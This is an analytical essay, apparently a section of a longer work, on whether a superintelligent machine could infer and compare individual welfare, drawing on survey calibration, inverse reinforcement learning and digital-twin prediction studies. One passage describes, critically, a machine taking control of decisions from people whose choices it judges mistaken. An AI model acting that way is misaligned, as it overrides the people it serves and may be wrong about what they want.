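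Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, looked for a correction. They asked 3,358 online workers to rate their lives from 0 to 100, and also to answer 18 calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. One asked how dark a grey circle was. If two people look at the same circle and one says 60 while the other says 75, the difference probably comes from how they use numbers. The researchers summarise a person's habits with two quantities:

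person's answer = shifter + stretcher × average respondent's answer

Someone with a shifter of 10 and a stretcher of 0.8 avoids the ends of the scale, answering 66 where the average respondent would answer 70, and 26 instead of 20.

People who gave higher numbers for the shapes also tended to give higher numbers for their lives, though the correlation was only 0.12. The correlation was 0.39 for calibration questions that described an imagined situation in the respondent's life, but this may be too high because people may fill in missing details from their own circumstances. Correcting for scale use and random error removed more than half of the variance in reported well-being, so much of the apparent inequality in happiness came from how people answered. A machine that concentrated on the lowest scorers would spend some of its effort on people whose scores are low only because of how they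 use the scale.

The correction works better for groups than for individuals. With so few calibration questions, the estimate for any one person is biased and noisy, so Benjamin and colleagues correct averages and other group statistics. A superintelligence could ask each person thousands of questions and remove most of the noise. It would still have to assume that people rate happiness the way they rate circles, but only about three-fifths of the variation in scale use came from habits that apply to every subject. The method also assumes that everyone would rank the possible states in the same order. Benjamin and colleagues admit this may not hold for life satisfaction, because people weigh the parts of a life differently.

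Scale use also changes over time. When some respondents answered again, typically seven weeks later, only about half of the variance in the shifter had persisted, compared with nearly 90% for the stretcher. If someone's answer rises from 6 to 7, their life may have improved or their use of the scale may have shifted.

### Can anyone compare two people's welfare?

Even a perfect correction for how people use numbers might not show whether one person gains more than another loses. The economist Robbins (1932) argued that it couldn't, because nobody can look into two people's minds and compare their satisfaction. He felt "indignation" at being told, as if it were a scientific fact, that he and his neighbour were equally capable of satisfaction. But he was willing to accept this as a convenient assumption, and believed that modern societies built on any other would be unstable. According to Happier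 Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, economists came to associate utility with preferences and effectively gave up comparing feelings. Interest in such comparisons began to return in the 1970s.

Hibbard's position is close to Robbins's. He concedes in his book that "no rigorous basis exists" for simply adding people's values, and he defends equal limits for everyone as a democratic principle that serves social stability. He also argues that a powerful machine that could not combine people's values would have to serve one person, who would become a dictator.

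John Harsanyi, also an economist, was more hopeful. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, assumed that individuals and society both follow the standard rules for rational choice under risk, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It follows that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities, but the proof does not fix the weights. Harsanyi thought the weights depend on value judgments when observers know little about the individuals, and have a more objective basis when observers know a lot. He argued that if two people are alike in everything anyone can observe, there is no good reason to suppose that one of them feels more.

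A superintelligence would know far more about people than any economist does, so Harsanyi's view supports Hibbard's. But Harsanyi's argument is strongest for people who are nearly alike. If two people have different brains and histories, someone still has to decide how much welfare each difference is worth, and more data about each person doesn't settle that. Some comparisons are still clear. Hardly anyone doubts that a person being tortured is worse off than a person with a stubbed toe. But most policies involve moderate gains and losses, which are harder to compare.

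A machine must also make different comparisons between people depending on how it combines their ratings. Averaging the ratings requires only that gains and losses be comparable between people. Maximising the lowest rating requires knowing who is worse off, but not by how much. Hibbard's compromise with the function f requires both kinds of comparison, which is more than either of the rules it is meant to replace requires.

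### Testing the limit from 0 to 1

Hibbard's limit leaves people free to use different parts of the range. Suppose a policy raises Ann from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers Ben from 0.9 to 0.6. Suppose also that 0.4 and 0.6 are the lowest and highest ratings Ann gives to any future, while Ben uses the entire scale. The machine could take Ann's numbers as they are, or stretch them so that her worst future counts as 0 and her best as 1:

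| | Ann before | Ann after | Ben before | Ben after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings as given | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Ann's ratings stretched | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The policy scores lower than leaving things alone on the ratings as given, but much higher once the machine stretches Ann's ratings. Giving extra weight to low ratings does not settle which option is better. When this is done by taking square roots, leaving things alone still scores higher on the ratings as given, by 0.791 to 0.775.

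Hibbard's equations use the ratings as given, so people can have different amounts of influence even though the same limits apply to everyone. Hibbard notes that someone who rates every future the same has no influence on the machine's choice. By the same logic, Ann has at most a fifth of the influence of someone who uses the full range. Stretching the ratings would give them both the same range, a method philosophers call the zero-one rule. Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that this rule is the only way to compare people's preferences, but that it is unfair because it treats a person with mild preferences as though they had as much at stake as a person with intense ones. He concluded that well-being cannot consist in satisfied preferences. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub disputes that the rule is the only way, and adds that Hausman's reasoning would also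 undermine other plausible accounts of well-being.

The result of stretching also depends on which futures the machine asks about. If it adds a catastrophe that Ann rates 0, her range becomes 0 to 0.6. The policy now moves her stretched score from 0.67 to 1, so her gain falls from 1 to 0.33, although she feels the same about the policy. The policy still wins, but by a much smaller margin.

Whether to stretch Ann's ratings depends on why her range is narrow. If no future matters very much to her, her ratings are accurate and stretching them exaggerates her gain. If she cares as much as Ben does but avoids extreme numbers, the unstretched ratings leave out most of what she has at stake. She would answer 0.4 and 0.6 in either case, and we can't find out which is true by asking for more ratings of the same kind. Benjamin and colleagues describe this as the fundamental identification problem of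 scale use. People differ both in their states and in how they report them, and each answer mixes the two.

Calibration questions would help if Ann also rated a nearly black circle 0.6, because that would suggest she avoids high numbers in general. If she used the full scale for circles, we still couldn't tell whether she was placid or reserved only about her own life. Nor can we use her choices to find a common unit for comparing her happiness with other people's, because multiplying all her utilities by ten would leave her choices the same but make her count ten times as much in the sum.

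## Can what is good for a person be inferred from that person's behaviour?

Ann's choices cannot show how much she has at stake compared with Ben, but they might show what is better or worse for her. Russell's proposal depends on this, because his machines learn what people want mainly by watching what they do.

The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with the behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it.

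### Working backwards from choices

Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because every action is then as good as any other.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that reward functions that fit behaviour equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. Suppose a woman takes the bus to a swimming pool every morning. One reward function gives her 10 for the swim and nothing for the bus ride, while another gives her 4 for the swim and 6 for the ride. Both predict that she will go. But if the pool closes and the bus keeps running, only the second gives her a reason to take it. A welfare model would face this problem constantly, because it has to compare futures in which nobody has yet lived.

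Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that an observer can work out a person's rewards by watching them in sufficiently different environments, provided the observer knows how the person turns rewards into choices. For the swimmer, it might be enough to also observe a few mornings when the pool is closed.

The method already works well for some tasks. Rawat and Rust describe how engineers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. But travellers usually know where they want to go and are fairly good at getting there, which makes their wants easier to infer.

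To allow for mistakes, researchers usually assume that people choose better options more often, according to an exponential formula:

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) ÷ Σ e^(βQ(b))

Q(a) is the total reward a person can expect after choosing option a, and the sum runs over all the options b. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose tea is worth 2 to someone and coffee is worth 1. If β is 1, they choose tea with probability e² ÷ (e² + e¹) = 0.73. If β is 3, the probability rises to 0.95, and if β is 0, they choose at random. An observer who knows that β is 1 and sees the person choose tea 73% of the time can work backwards to infer that tea is worth 1 more than coffee. Skalse and Abate showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that inferences from this model are more robust to wrong assumptions than inferences from a model that assumes perfect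 choices. In particular, a wrong β changes the size of the inferred rewards but not their order.

The formula treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If he smokes on 95 of every 100 occasions when he could, the formula with β at 1 implies that smoking is worth 2.94 more to him than not smoking. A machine could use this to predict very well when he will smoke, but it would also conclude that it should supply him with cigarettes.

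### Opposite desires, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that we cannot tell from behaviour alone which model of human weakness is better. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour π, so p(R) = π. The planner includes all the person's skills and failings. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

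Their theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Other planners work too. Tom smokes and says he wants to stop, and at least four accounts fit everything he does and says:

| What Tom wants | How he turns wants into behaviour | What a machine serving his wants would do |
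|---|---|---|
| To stop smoking | He plans sensibly but gives in to temptation | Help him stop |
| To smoke, and to look as if he is trying to stop | He does whatever gets him what he wants | Supply cigarettes and praise his efforts |
| Not to smoke, and not to look as if he is trying to stop | He always does what he wants least | Take away his cigarettes and tell people he isn't trying |
| Nothing | Habit produces everything he does and says | Anything at all |

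The rational Tom who wants to smoke and the anti-rational Tom who wants not to smoke have opposite reward functions, R and minus R. They behave identically because maximizing R is the same as minimizing minus R.

More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what Tom would do in every possible situation, including if the price doubled or a friend hid his cigarettes. All four accounts predict the same responses. The swimmer's case was easier because both explanations assumed that she pursues what she wants. Without any such assumption, the machine can't guarantee a small loss either, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

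A superintelligence might try to settle the matter by examining Tom's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player, Alice, who matches the bet of a confident opponent, Bob. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Someone who could read her decision procedure could see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. But they would first have to know which signals in her brain represent the cards, Bob and winning, which again requires assumptions.

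### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Hibbard's π_model picks the shortest of the programs that fit its history equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same test to explanations of a person's behaviour. Suppose a program of 1,000 lines reproduces all of Tom's behaviour. Adding a line that sets his reward to zero turns it into the account in which he wants nothing. Adding two minus signs turns any account into its anti-rational mirror image. These absurd accounts are therefore about as short as any account can be.

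The shortest program that reproduces Tom's behaviour might contain both his wish to stop and his weakness for cigarettes, because together they explain his behaviour simply. Even then, we could not tell from the program's length which part represents what he wants, and we could label the whole program "habit" while adding almost nothing to that length.

A realistic account also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account would need a great many such details, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that it is probably longer than the absurd ones, though they argue for this part without proving it.

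### Where the missing assumptions could come from

The machine therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. One such assumption, that people's calm statements about their own lives count for more than what they do during a craving, would lead the machine to help Tom stop smoking. Another, that people show what they want by what they spend money on, would lead it to supply him with cigarettes. Tom's behaviour fits both assumptions, so the designers need some other basis for choosing between them.

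People already make such assumptions about one another, and they often agree. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people the route of someone who had previously chosen a vegetarian café. The person set off towards the café but passed a doughnut shop on the way and ate at the doughnut shop instead. Participants rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation.

The researchers built the same idea into a program through hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, a cigarette gives Tom pleasure worth 4, and skipping it gives him a benefit worth 10 after four days. With the packet in his hand, the cigarette is worth 4 and the benefit 10 ÷ 5 = 2, so he smokes. Ten days earlier, the cigarette was worth 4 ÷ 11 = 0.36 and the benefit 10 ÷ 15 = 0.67, so he planned not to smoke. In another example, a person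 chose doughnuts on two visits out of three, and the program still gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café.

This matches how most of us would see the case. But the program treats the values before discounting as what the person really wants, so it gives Tom's plans priority over what he chooses when he is holding the packet. That is a normative assumption too. People share it in simple cases, but they don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational.

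A machine could also combine what people do with what they say. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that learn from comparisons between two possible courses of action, and methods that learn from behaviour. The theorem still applies, because answering a question is also behaviour. But if the machine assumes that people are usually sincere, it can learn a great deal from Tom's answers and check them against his other actions. For instance, if he secretly throws away full packets, a wish to impress others is no longer a good explanation for his answers.

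A person's mistakes can reveal what they prefer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever nearby reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal the preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which does reveal it, but only to an observer who knows that the person is over-optimistic.

### Learning people's weaknesses from data

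Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether software could discover such biases for itself. They simulated agents that moved around small grids with rewards on some squares. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, misjudged risks or gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network learned how the agents planned and then inferred what they wanted. The researchers measured how much of the available reward a machine would obtain by acting on these inferences:

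| How the software modelled the agents' planning | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that they planned perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assumed the exponential formula | 79.7% |
| Started from perfect planning, then adapted to the data | 86.4% |
| Learned first from agents whose rewards it already knew | 89.5% |
| Learned planning and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

Learning the biases helped only when the software began with an assumption that people plan fairly well or with examples of what they wanted. Using a neural network also considerably reduced the reward obtained. For agents that planned perfectly, an exact calculation obtained 98.1% of the possible reward, about ten percentage points more than the best network.

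The version that learned from scratch predicted behaviour better than the other networks. In new grids, it correctly predicted 72.4% of perfect planners' moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from perfect planning and then adapted. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Accuracy in predicting what people will do is therefore weak evidence that a model has correctly inferred what they want. These experiments used simple simulated agents, and real people may have biases that nobody has thought to simulate. The next section examines how accurately models predict the behaviour of real individuals.

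Language models offer a newer source of assumptions. They learn from novels, advice columns and court judgments, which are full of people who wanted one thing and did another. Such a model will probably infer that Tom wants to stop, without anyone having to write down a theory of temptation. This is a practical advantage over earlier methods, which needed a separate model for each weakness.

But the assumptions still come from people, and a language model can learn their prejudices along with their good sense. A model trained only on texts from 1900 might treat a woman who wanted a career as confused about her own happiness, and more text from the same period would not correct this.

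Language models' stated preferences can also differ from their choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the preferences models expressed in dedicated tests with their choices in strategic games. The tests suggested more concern for others and the environment than the choices did. Estimating preferences together with flaws in decision-making worked better on most measures than assuming near-perfect planning. So a model's stated preferences may be a poor guide to how it will act, even if its view of Tom is right.

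### What a wrong assumption costs

No model of human decision-making will be perfect, and small errors in the model can cause large errors in what a machine infers from a person's behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all ways of behaving identically, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. However slightly the machine misjudges a person's discount rate or the consequences of actions, the distance between the true and inferred reward functions can reach 0.5. Tiny errors in the record of the person's behaviour can make the distance even larger.

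The discount rate has a large effect over long periods. Suppose Tom smokes on half of all occasions, so that the formula gives equal present value to the pleasure of smoking and to better health 30 years from now. If he discounts the future by 3% a year, better health must be worth about 2.5 times as much to him as the pleasure. At 5%, it must be worth about 4.7 times as much. Researchers' estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely.

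The proofs concern the worst case and do not show how often such large errors would occur. Excluding strange reward functions in advance might restore some guarantees, but designers would have to be sure they had not excluded the true one. Skalse and Abate also suggest combining behaviour with other evidence and designing machines that allow for errors in the inferred rewards.

Beliefs cause a similar problem. If Tom smokes "light" cigarettes because he thinks they are harmless, a machine that overlooks this belief may infer that he cares little about his health. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, warns that inferred rewards can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. For example, a model that ignores car ownership may infer that a commuter without a car prefers buses. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds that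 behaviour only partly reveals an agent's picture of the world, which limits how well anyone can predict the agent's actions when circumstances change.

People may also still be learning what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues study this situation in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), using the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero over time. A machine can then learn which option is best for the person, but no method is guaranteed to learn how much better it is than the others. If the person's choices also settle into the exponential pattern, a machine can learn the sizes of the rewards too, simply by counting those choices. A welfare model needs those sizes to weigh one person's gains against another's.

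The danger grows when a machine can overrule people. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot would best serve an irrational person's preferences by taking control from that person. If it inferred that Tom's smoking was a mistake, for example, it could serve his inferred preferences better by making the decision for him. If it were wrong about which choices were mistakes, it would be taking control from people who knew what they wanted.

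### Wanting something and benefiting from it

Suppose the machine gets all of this right and knows exactly what everyone prefers. It still may not know what is good for them.

Some preferences rest on false beliefs. Tom may prefer light cigarettes only because he thinks they are safe, but smoking them still harms him. A common remedy is to use the preferences he would have if he knew all the relevant facts. But nobody has observed Tom with that knowledge, so the machine would have to predict how it would change him, and his present behaviour gives only indirect evidence of that.

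People also have preferences about other people's lives. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger gets what she wants, although the operation may leave her worse off. This matters when a machine adds up preferences. Suppose it must choose which of two patients to treat first, and each would gain 1 unit from the treatment. One patient has ten friends who each value that patient's recovery at 0.2 units, so treating that patient scores 3, while treating the patient without friends scores 1. Part of the difference may be fair, since the friends would grieve. But their preferences would count just as much if they never learned what happened, and then the popular patient would get priority even though the friends were no better off.

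A person's informed preference about their own life may conflict with their welfare. For example, a doctor might choose to spend ten exhausting years in a war zone, knowing what that would involve. Whether this choice conflicts with the doctor's welfare depends on which account of a good life is correct. The doctor would behave the same way whichever account is correct, so a superintelligence could not learn from that behaviour which one to use.

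## How accurately can one person's answers, satisfaction and future be predicted?

A welfare model has to make predictions about particular people, whichever account of a good life its designers choose. Researchers have tested how well computers predict a person's answers to questions, satisfaction with life, and life events several years ahead. Some of these tests used weak models or little data, so they are a better guide to current methods than to what a superintelligence could do.

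### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that uses detailed data about one real person to predict how that person would answer questions. Digital twins are the closest thing yet to the simulated people in Hibbard's design.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues built AI twins of 1,052 Americans. As Kinzinger and Hartmann describe in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), an AI interviewed each person for two hours, and a language model then used the transcript, about 6,500 words long, to answer survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and their answers sometimes changed. Park and colleagues therefore divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency, so a score of 1 means the twin matched the person's answers as well as the person did two weeks later. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes,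 the twins scored 0.83 with interviews alone, 0.86 with interviews and survey answers, and 0.74 with only demographic facts. The score on economic games was 0.66.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test at Columbia University. They gave each digital twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The people and their twins answered the same questions, which measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article.

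Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated a correlation, which is 1 if the twins differ from one another exactly as the people do, and 0 if there is no relationship.

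| Information about each person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of extra answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographic facts alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They improved the correlation more, but it remained low.

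### Why the results look so different

An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 above the 0.629 that random answers score. A language model with no information about a person can do much better than random by giving typical answers, because many people's answers are fairly typical.

Dividing accuracy by people's own consistency also raises the score. In an earlier test of the 500-question twins, this division raised accuracy from 72% to 88% because people matched their own earlier answers only about 82% of the time. The division is fair, since a twin shouldn't be expected to predict passing moods, but the result is hard to compare with an undivided score. Peng and colleagues add that the earlier tests relied on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the language models' training data.

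The correlations differ for another reason. Park and colleagues compared answers across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues compared them across people for each question. Suppose Mia and Omar rate how much they enjoy three parts of their lives, and a program makes the same guess for both:

| | Seeing friends | Job | Commuting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Omar | 8 | 4 | 2 |
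| The program's guess for both | 8 | 6 | 3 |

Across the three questions, the guess correlates with Mia's answers at more than 0.99 and with Omar's at 0.95, because both prefer friends to work and work to commuting. But the program has no information about either person, so its guess doesn't reflect that Mia enjoys her job much more than Omar does.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds of correlation for the same digital twins. The correlations within one person's set of answers were medium to large, but the correlations across people were mostly below 0.30 and were no better than chance on about half of the tasks.

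A machine that acts on individuals needs the correlation across people to be high, because a model of one person is useful to it only if the model shows how that person differs from everyone else. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 identifies which of two people has the higher score about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A high correlation would not be enough for every purpose. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4, and their twins answer 3 and 5. The order is right, so a machine could find the person who feels less in control, but both twins' answers are a point too high. To weigh one person's gain against another's, a machine needs the right levels as well as the right order.

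### What the 2026 tests add

Kinzinger and Hartmann built digital twins of 500 people from a large German household survey and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. The best versions reached an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation across people of 0.590. A correlation that high is enough to put two people in the right order about 70% of the time. Using more answers per person helped, but with diminishing returns.

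These twins probably did better than Columbia's because the held-back questions came from the same survey as the answers they already had. Zhang and Ma similarly found that the answers most relevant to personality predicted results on a personality test nearly as well as a person's full record did. A welfare model would often lack such closely related answers, because it would have to predict how people would rate futures unlike anything they have described.

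A superintelligence also has to predict how an action would affect a particular person. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and found that digital twins (LLMs simulating particular people) could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer data improved some measures but did not reliably solve this problem. Suppose moving to the countryside makes half of all people 2 points happier and the other half 1 point less happy. The average effect is a gain of 0.5 points, so a machine that could predict only the average would move everybody, including the half who would be worse off.

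The twins' errors are also systematic. In the Columbia study, twins differed from one another less than people did on 154 of 164 outcomes, and their answers were closer to the language model's default answers than to those of the people they represented. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Twins can also choose the sensible option too often. Zhang and Ma tested five models on a scenario in which about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, and only 0.2% to 9.4% of each model's twins refused. If Hibbard's machine polled twins like these, it would overestimate how much people agree and would represent educated, well-off people best.

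Some poor results are partly due to how the models were tested. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, could predict a person's answers to a personality questionnaire from their Facebook posts. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, which were least reliable for people with extreme traits. But Facebook posts contain limited information about a person, and better models might get more out of them. Model quality is a less convincing explanation for the poor results in the Columbia study, because Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and no version achieved a correlation above 0.232.

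### Predicting life satisfaction

Researchers have also tested how well language models predict life satisfaction, which is Hibbard's target. They used the World Values Survey, in which people from dozens of countries rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 10.

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, gave four language models information about the circumstances and attitudes of 64,000 people from 64 countries. The models' predictions of each person's well-being were wrong by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. Ordinary regression, which fits a formula to other respondents' answers, was wrong by 1.37 points. The difference of up to 0.43 points is about as large as the effect of losing a job or getting married.

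The models made their largest errors on people who rated their lives at 4 or below. They gave too little weight to people's sense of freedom, and most gave too much to education. They also predicted much smaller differences between countries than actually existed. Among people in similar circumstances, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the models placed most countries within half a point of it. All four models were fairly small and are now outdated.

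*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) repeated the exercise in September 2026 with newer models and 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. The six models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, correctly predicted that people with higher incomes are more satisfied on average, and that poorer people differ more from one another than richer people. But their predictions varied too little within each income group, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of between 0.86 and 1.64 points, compared with 2.17 for real people. The predicted spread was 24% to 60% too small, and five of the six models underestimated it by more than half.

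Any program that gives its best single guess for each person will make guesses that vary less than the true ratings if it lacks information. If the known facts explain a quarter of the variance in satisfaction, the best guesses will be spread half as widely as the true ratings. Powdthavee found that regression also narrows the spread of predictions. A model could widen the spread by adding random errors, so a wider spread doesn't always mean better predictions.

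Compression would weaken a machine's efforts to help the worst off. Take the earlier example of five people whose happiness is 9, 8, 8, 7 and 2, and move each number 60% of the way towards the average:

| | Happiest | | | | Least happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True happiness | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Compressed prediction | 7.7 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 4.9 |

Under Hibbard's rule, with the square root as the function f, a one-point gain in happiness for the least happy person should count 1.96 times as much as the same gain for the happiest. With the compressed predictions, it counts only 1.23 times as much. The machine would therefore favour the happiest person whenever it could raise that person's happiness by about a quarter more than the least happy person's.

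An engineer could correct the predictions in this example by stretching them back out, because they are still in the right order. Real predictions also lose some of the order. If two people have the same job, income, family and attitudes, a model may predict a 7 for both, even though one is at 8 and the other at 2. Stretching can't separate them, because their predictions are identical. A machine is most likely to overlook people who are miserable in circumstances that suit almost everyone else.

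It would help if a model gave probabilities, such as a 10% chance that someone's satisfaction is 2, instead of a single guess. Hibbard's equations already use probabilities, so his machine could account for misery without knowing who was miserable. But the probabilities would have to be right. Powdthavee found that models broadly identified the income groups where very low satisfaction was concentrated but often misjudged how common it was. The machine could also ask people how satisfied they are, but it would still have to predict their satisfaction in other circumstances.

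Powdthavee took the profiles of 2,000 survey respondents, changed only their position on a ten-step income scale, and had Claude predict their satisfaction. The predictions rose by 0.154 points per step. A welfare model would need many predictions like this one, but we cannot check this one against the survey, which recorded each person at only one income.

### Predicting lives years ahead

The best-known attempt to predict individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which published its results in 2020. It used a study of thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Hundreds of researchers received data on the families from the child's birth to age 9 and competed to predict six outcomes at age 15.

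The researchers measured success by R². An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the predictions were no better than guessing the average for everyone, and a negative number means they were worse. They had 12,942 variables, but the best R² for school grades was 0.19 (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, 2023). Across the six outcomes, the best entries only modestly outperformed a formula with four variables.

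The six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, October 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and R² was zero or below for 31% of the outcomes. A selection of the results shows how much predictability varied between outcomes. The last column, calculated from R², gives the reduction in the typical error compared with predicting the average for everyone.

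| Outcome when the child was 15 | R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the child's parents were married to each other | 0.63 | 39% |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 38% |
| Household income | 0.53 | 31% |
| Child's grades | 0.17 | 9% |
| Main caregiver's satisfaction with life | 0.15 | 8% |
| Child's happiness | 0.03 | 2% |

Most of the outcomes at the top of the list describe bodies or family circumstances that change slowly or predictably. The outcomes closest to Hibbard's target were predicted much less accurately, partly because no model can predict random variation in how people answer the happiness scales.

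Complex methods added little. For the median outcome, they raised R² by 0.01 over a single-variable formula. For the caregiver's life satisfaction, they raised it from 0.12 to 0.15. For the child's height, a formula with only the child's sex and height at age 9 did almost as well as the complex methods, which had seemed to do far better.

These numbers do not show how accurate prediction can get, because Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and had data on only 2,121 families, sometimes with gaps of several years between surveys. They did not test language models or other recent approaches.

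### Records of whole populations

Governments in several countries keep registers of everyone's jobs, income, family and addresses, which provide far more cases. The best-known system to use them is life2vec. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and it reads a life as a series of events much as a language model reads words. According to *LifeSentence* (2026), training it on registers covering six million Danes showed that the sequence of events in a life helps to predict mortality and other outcomes. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) describes a similar project that turned the records of 6.9 million people into text. Transformers and other models that read the records in sequence were more accurate than simpler methods at predicting who would move house.

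*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. The competition allowed a direct comparison between predictions from large registers and predictions from a small survey. It measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model identifies most of the people who had a child and wrongly picks few others.

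The best model trained on registers covering four million people scored 0.59. It found 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of those it picked out had one. A life2vec-type transformer and a language model each scored 0.57. The best model trained on a survey of 987 people scored 0.76. It found 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of those it picked out had one. The survey model scored higher partly because births were more common in its sample. After the researchers adjusted for this, it scored 0.63, still no worse than the register model.

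The survey had an advantage because it recorded whether and when people intended to have children, information that millions of other people's records could not replace. A formula using only those answers scored 0.64.

### What more data and better methods could remove

A superintelligence would have better methods and probably far more data. Lundberg and colleagues show which errors these could remove. Group together all the people whose recorded data are identical. A model has to make the same prediction for everyone in the group, and the best one it can make is the group's average. Its average squared error then has two parts:

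average of (outcome − prediction)² = average of (outcome − group average)² + average of (group average − prediction)²

The first part on the right is *irreducible error*, which occurs because people with identical records lead different lives. The second is *learning error*, which occurs because the model has not found the correct average for the group.

The researchers interviewed 40 families from the Fragile Families study to see where these errors come from. The best model from the competition had predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy they call Charles, but he reported 1.75. That term he had been attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. If children with the same records as Charles averaged 3.0, then 0.15 of the 1.40 error would be learning error, and the other 1.25 would come from how Charles differed from those children.

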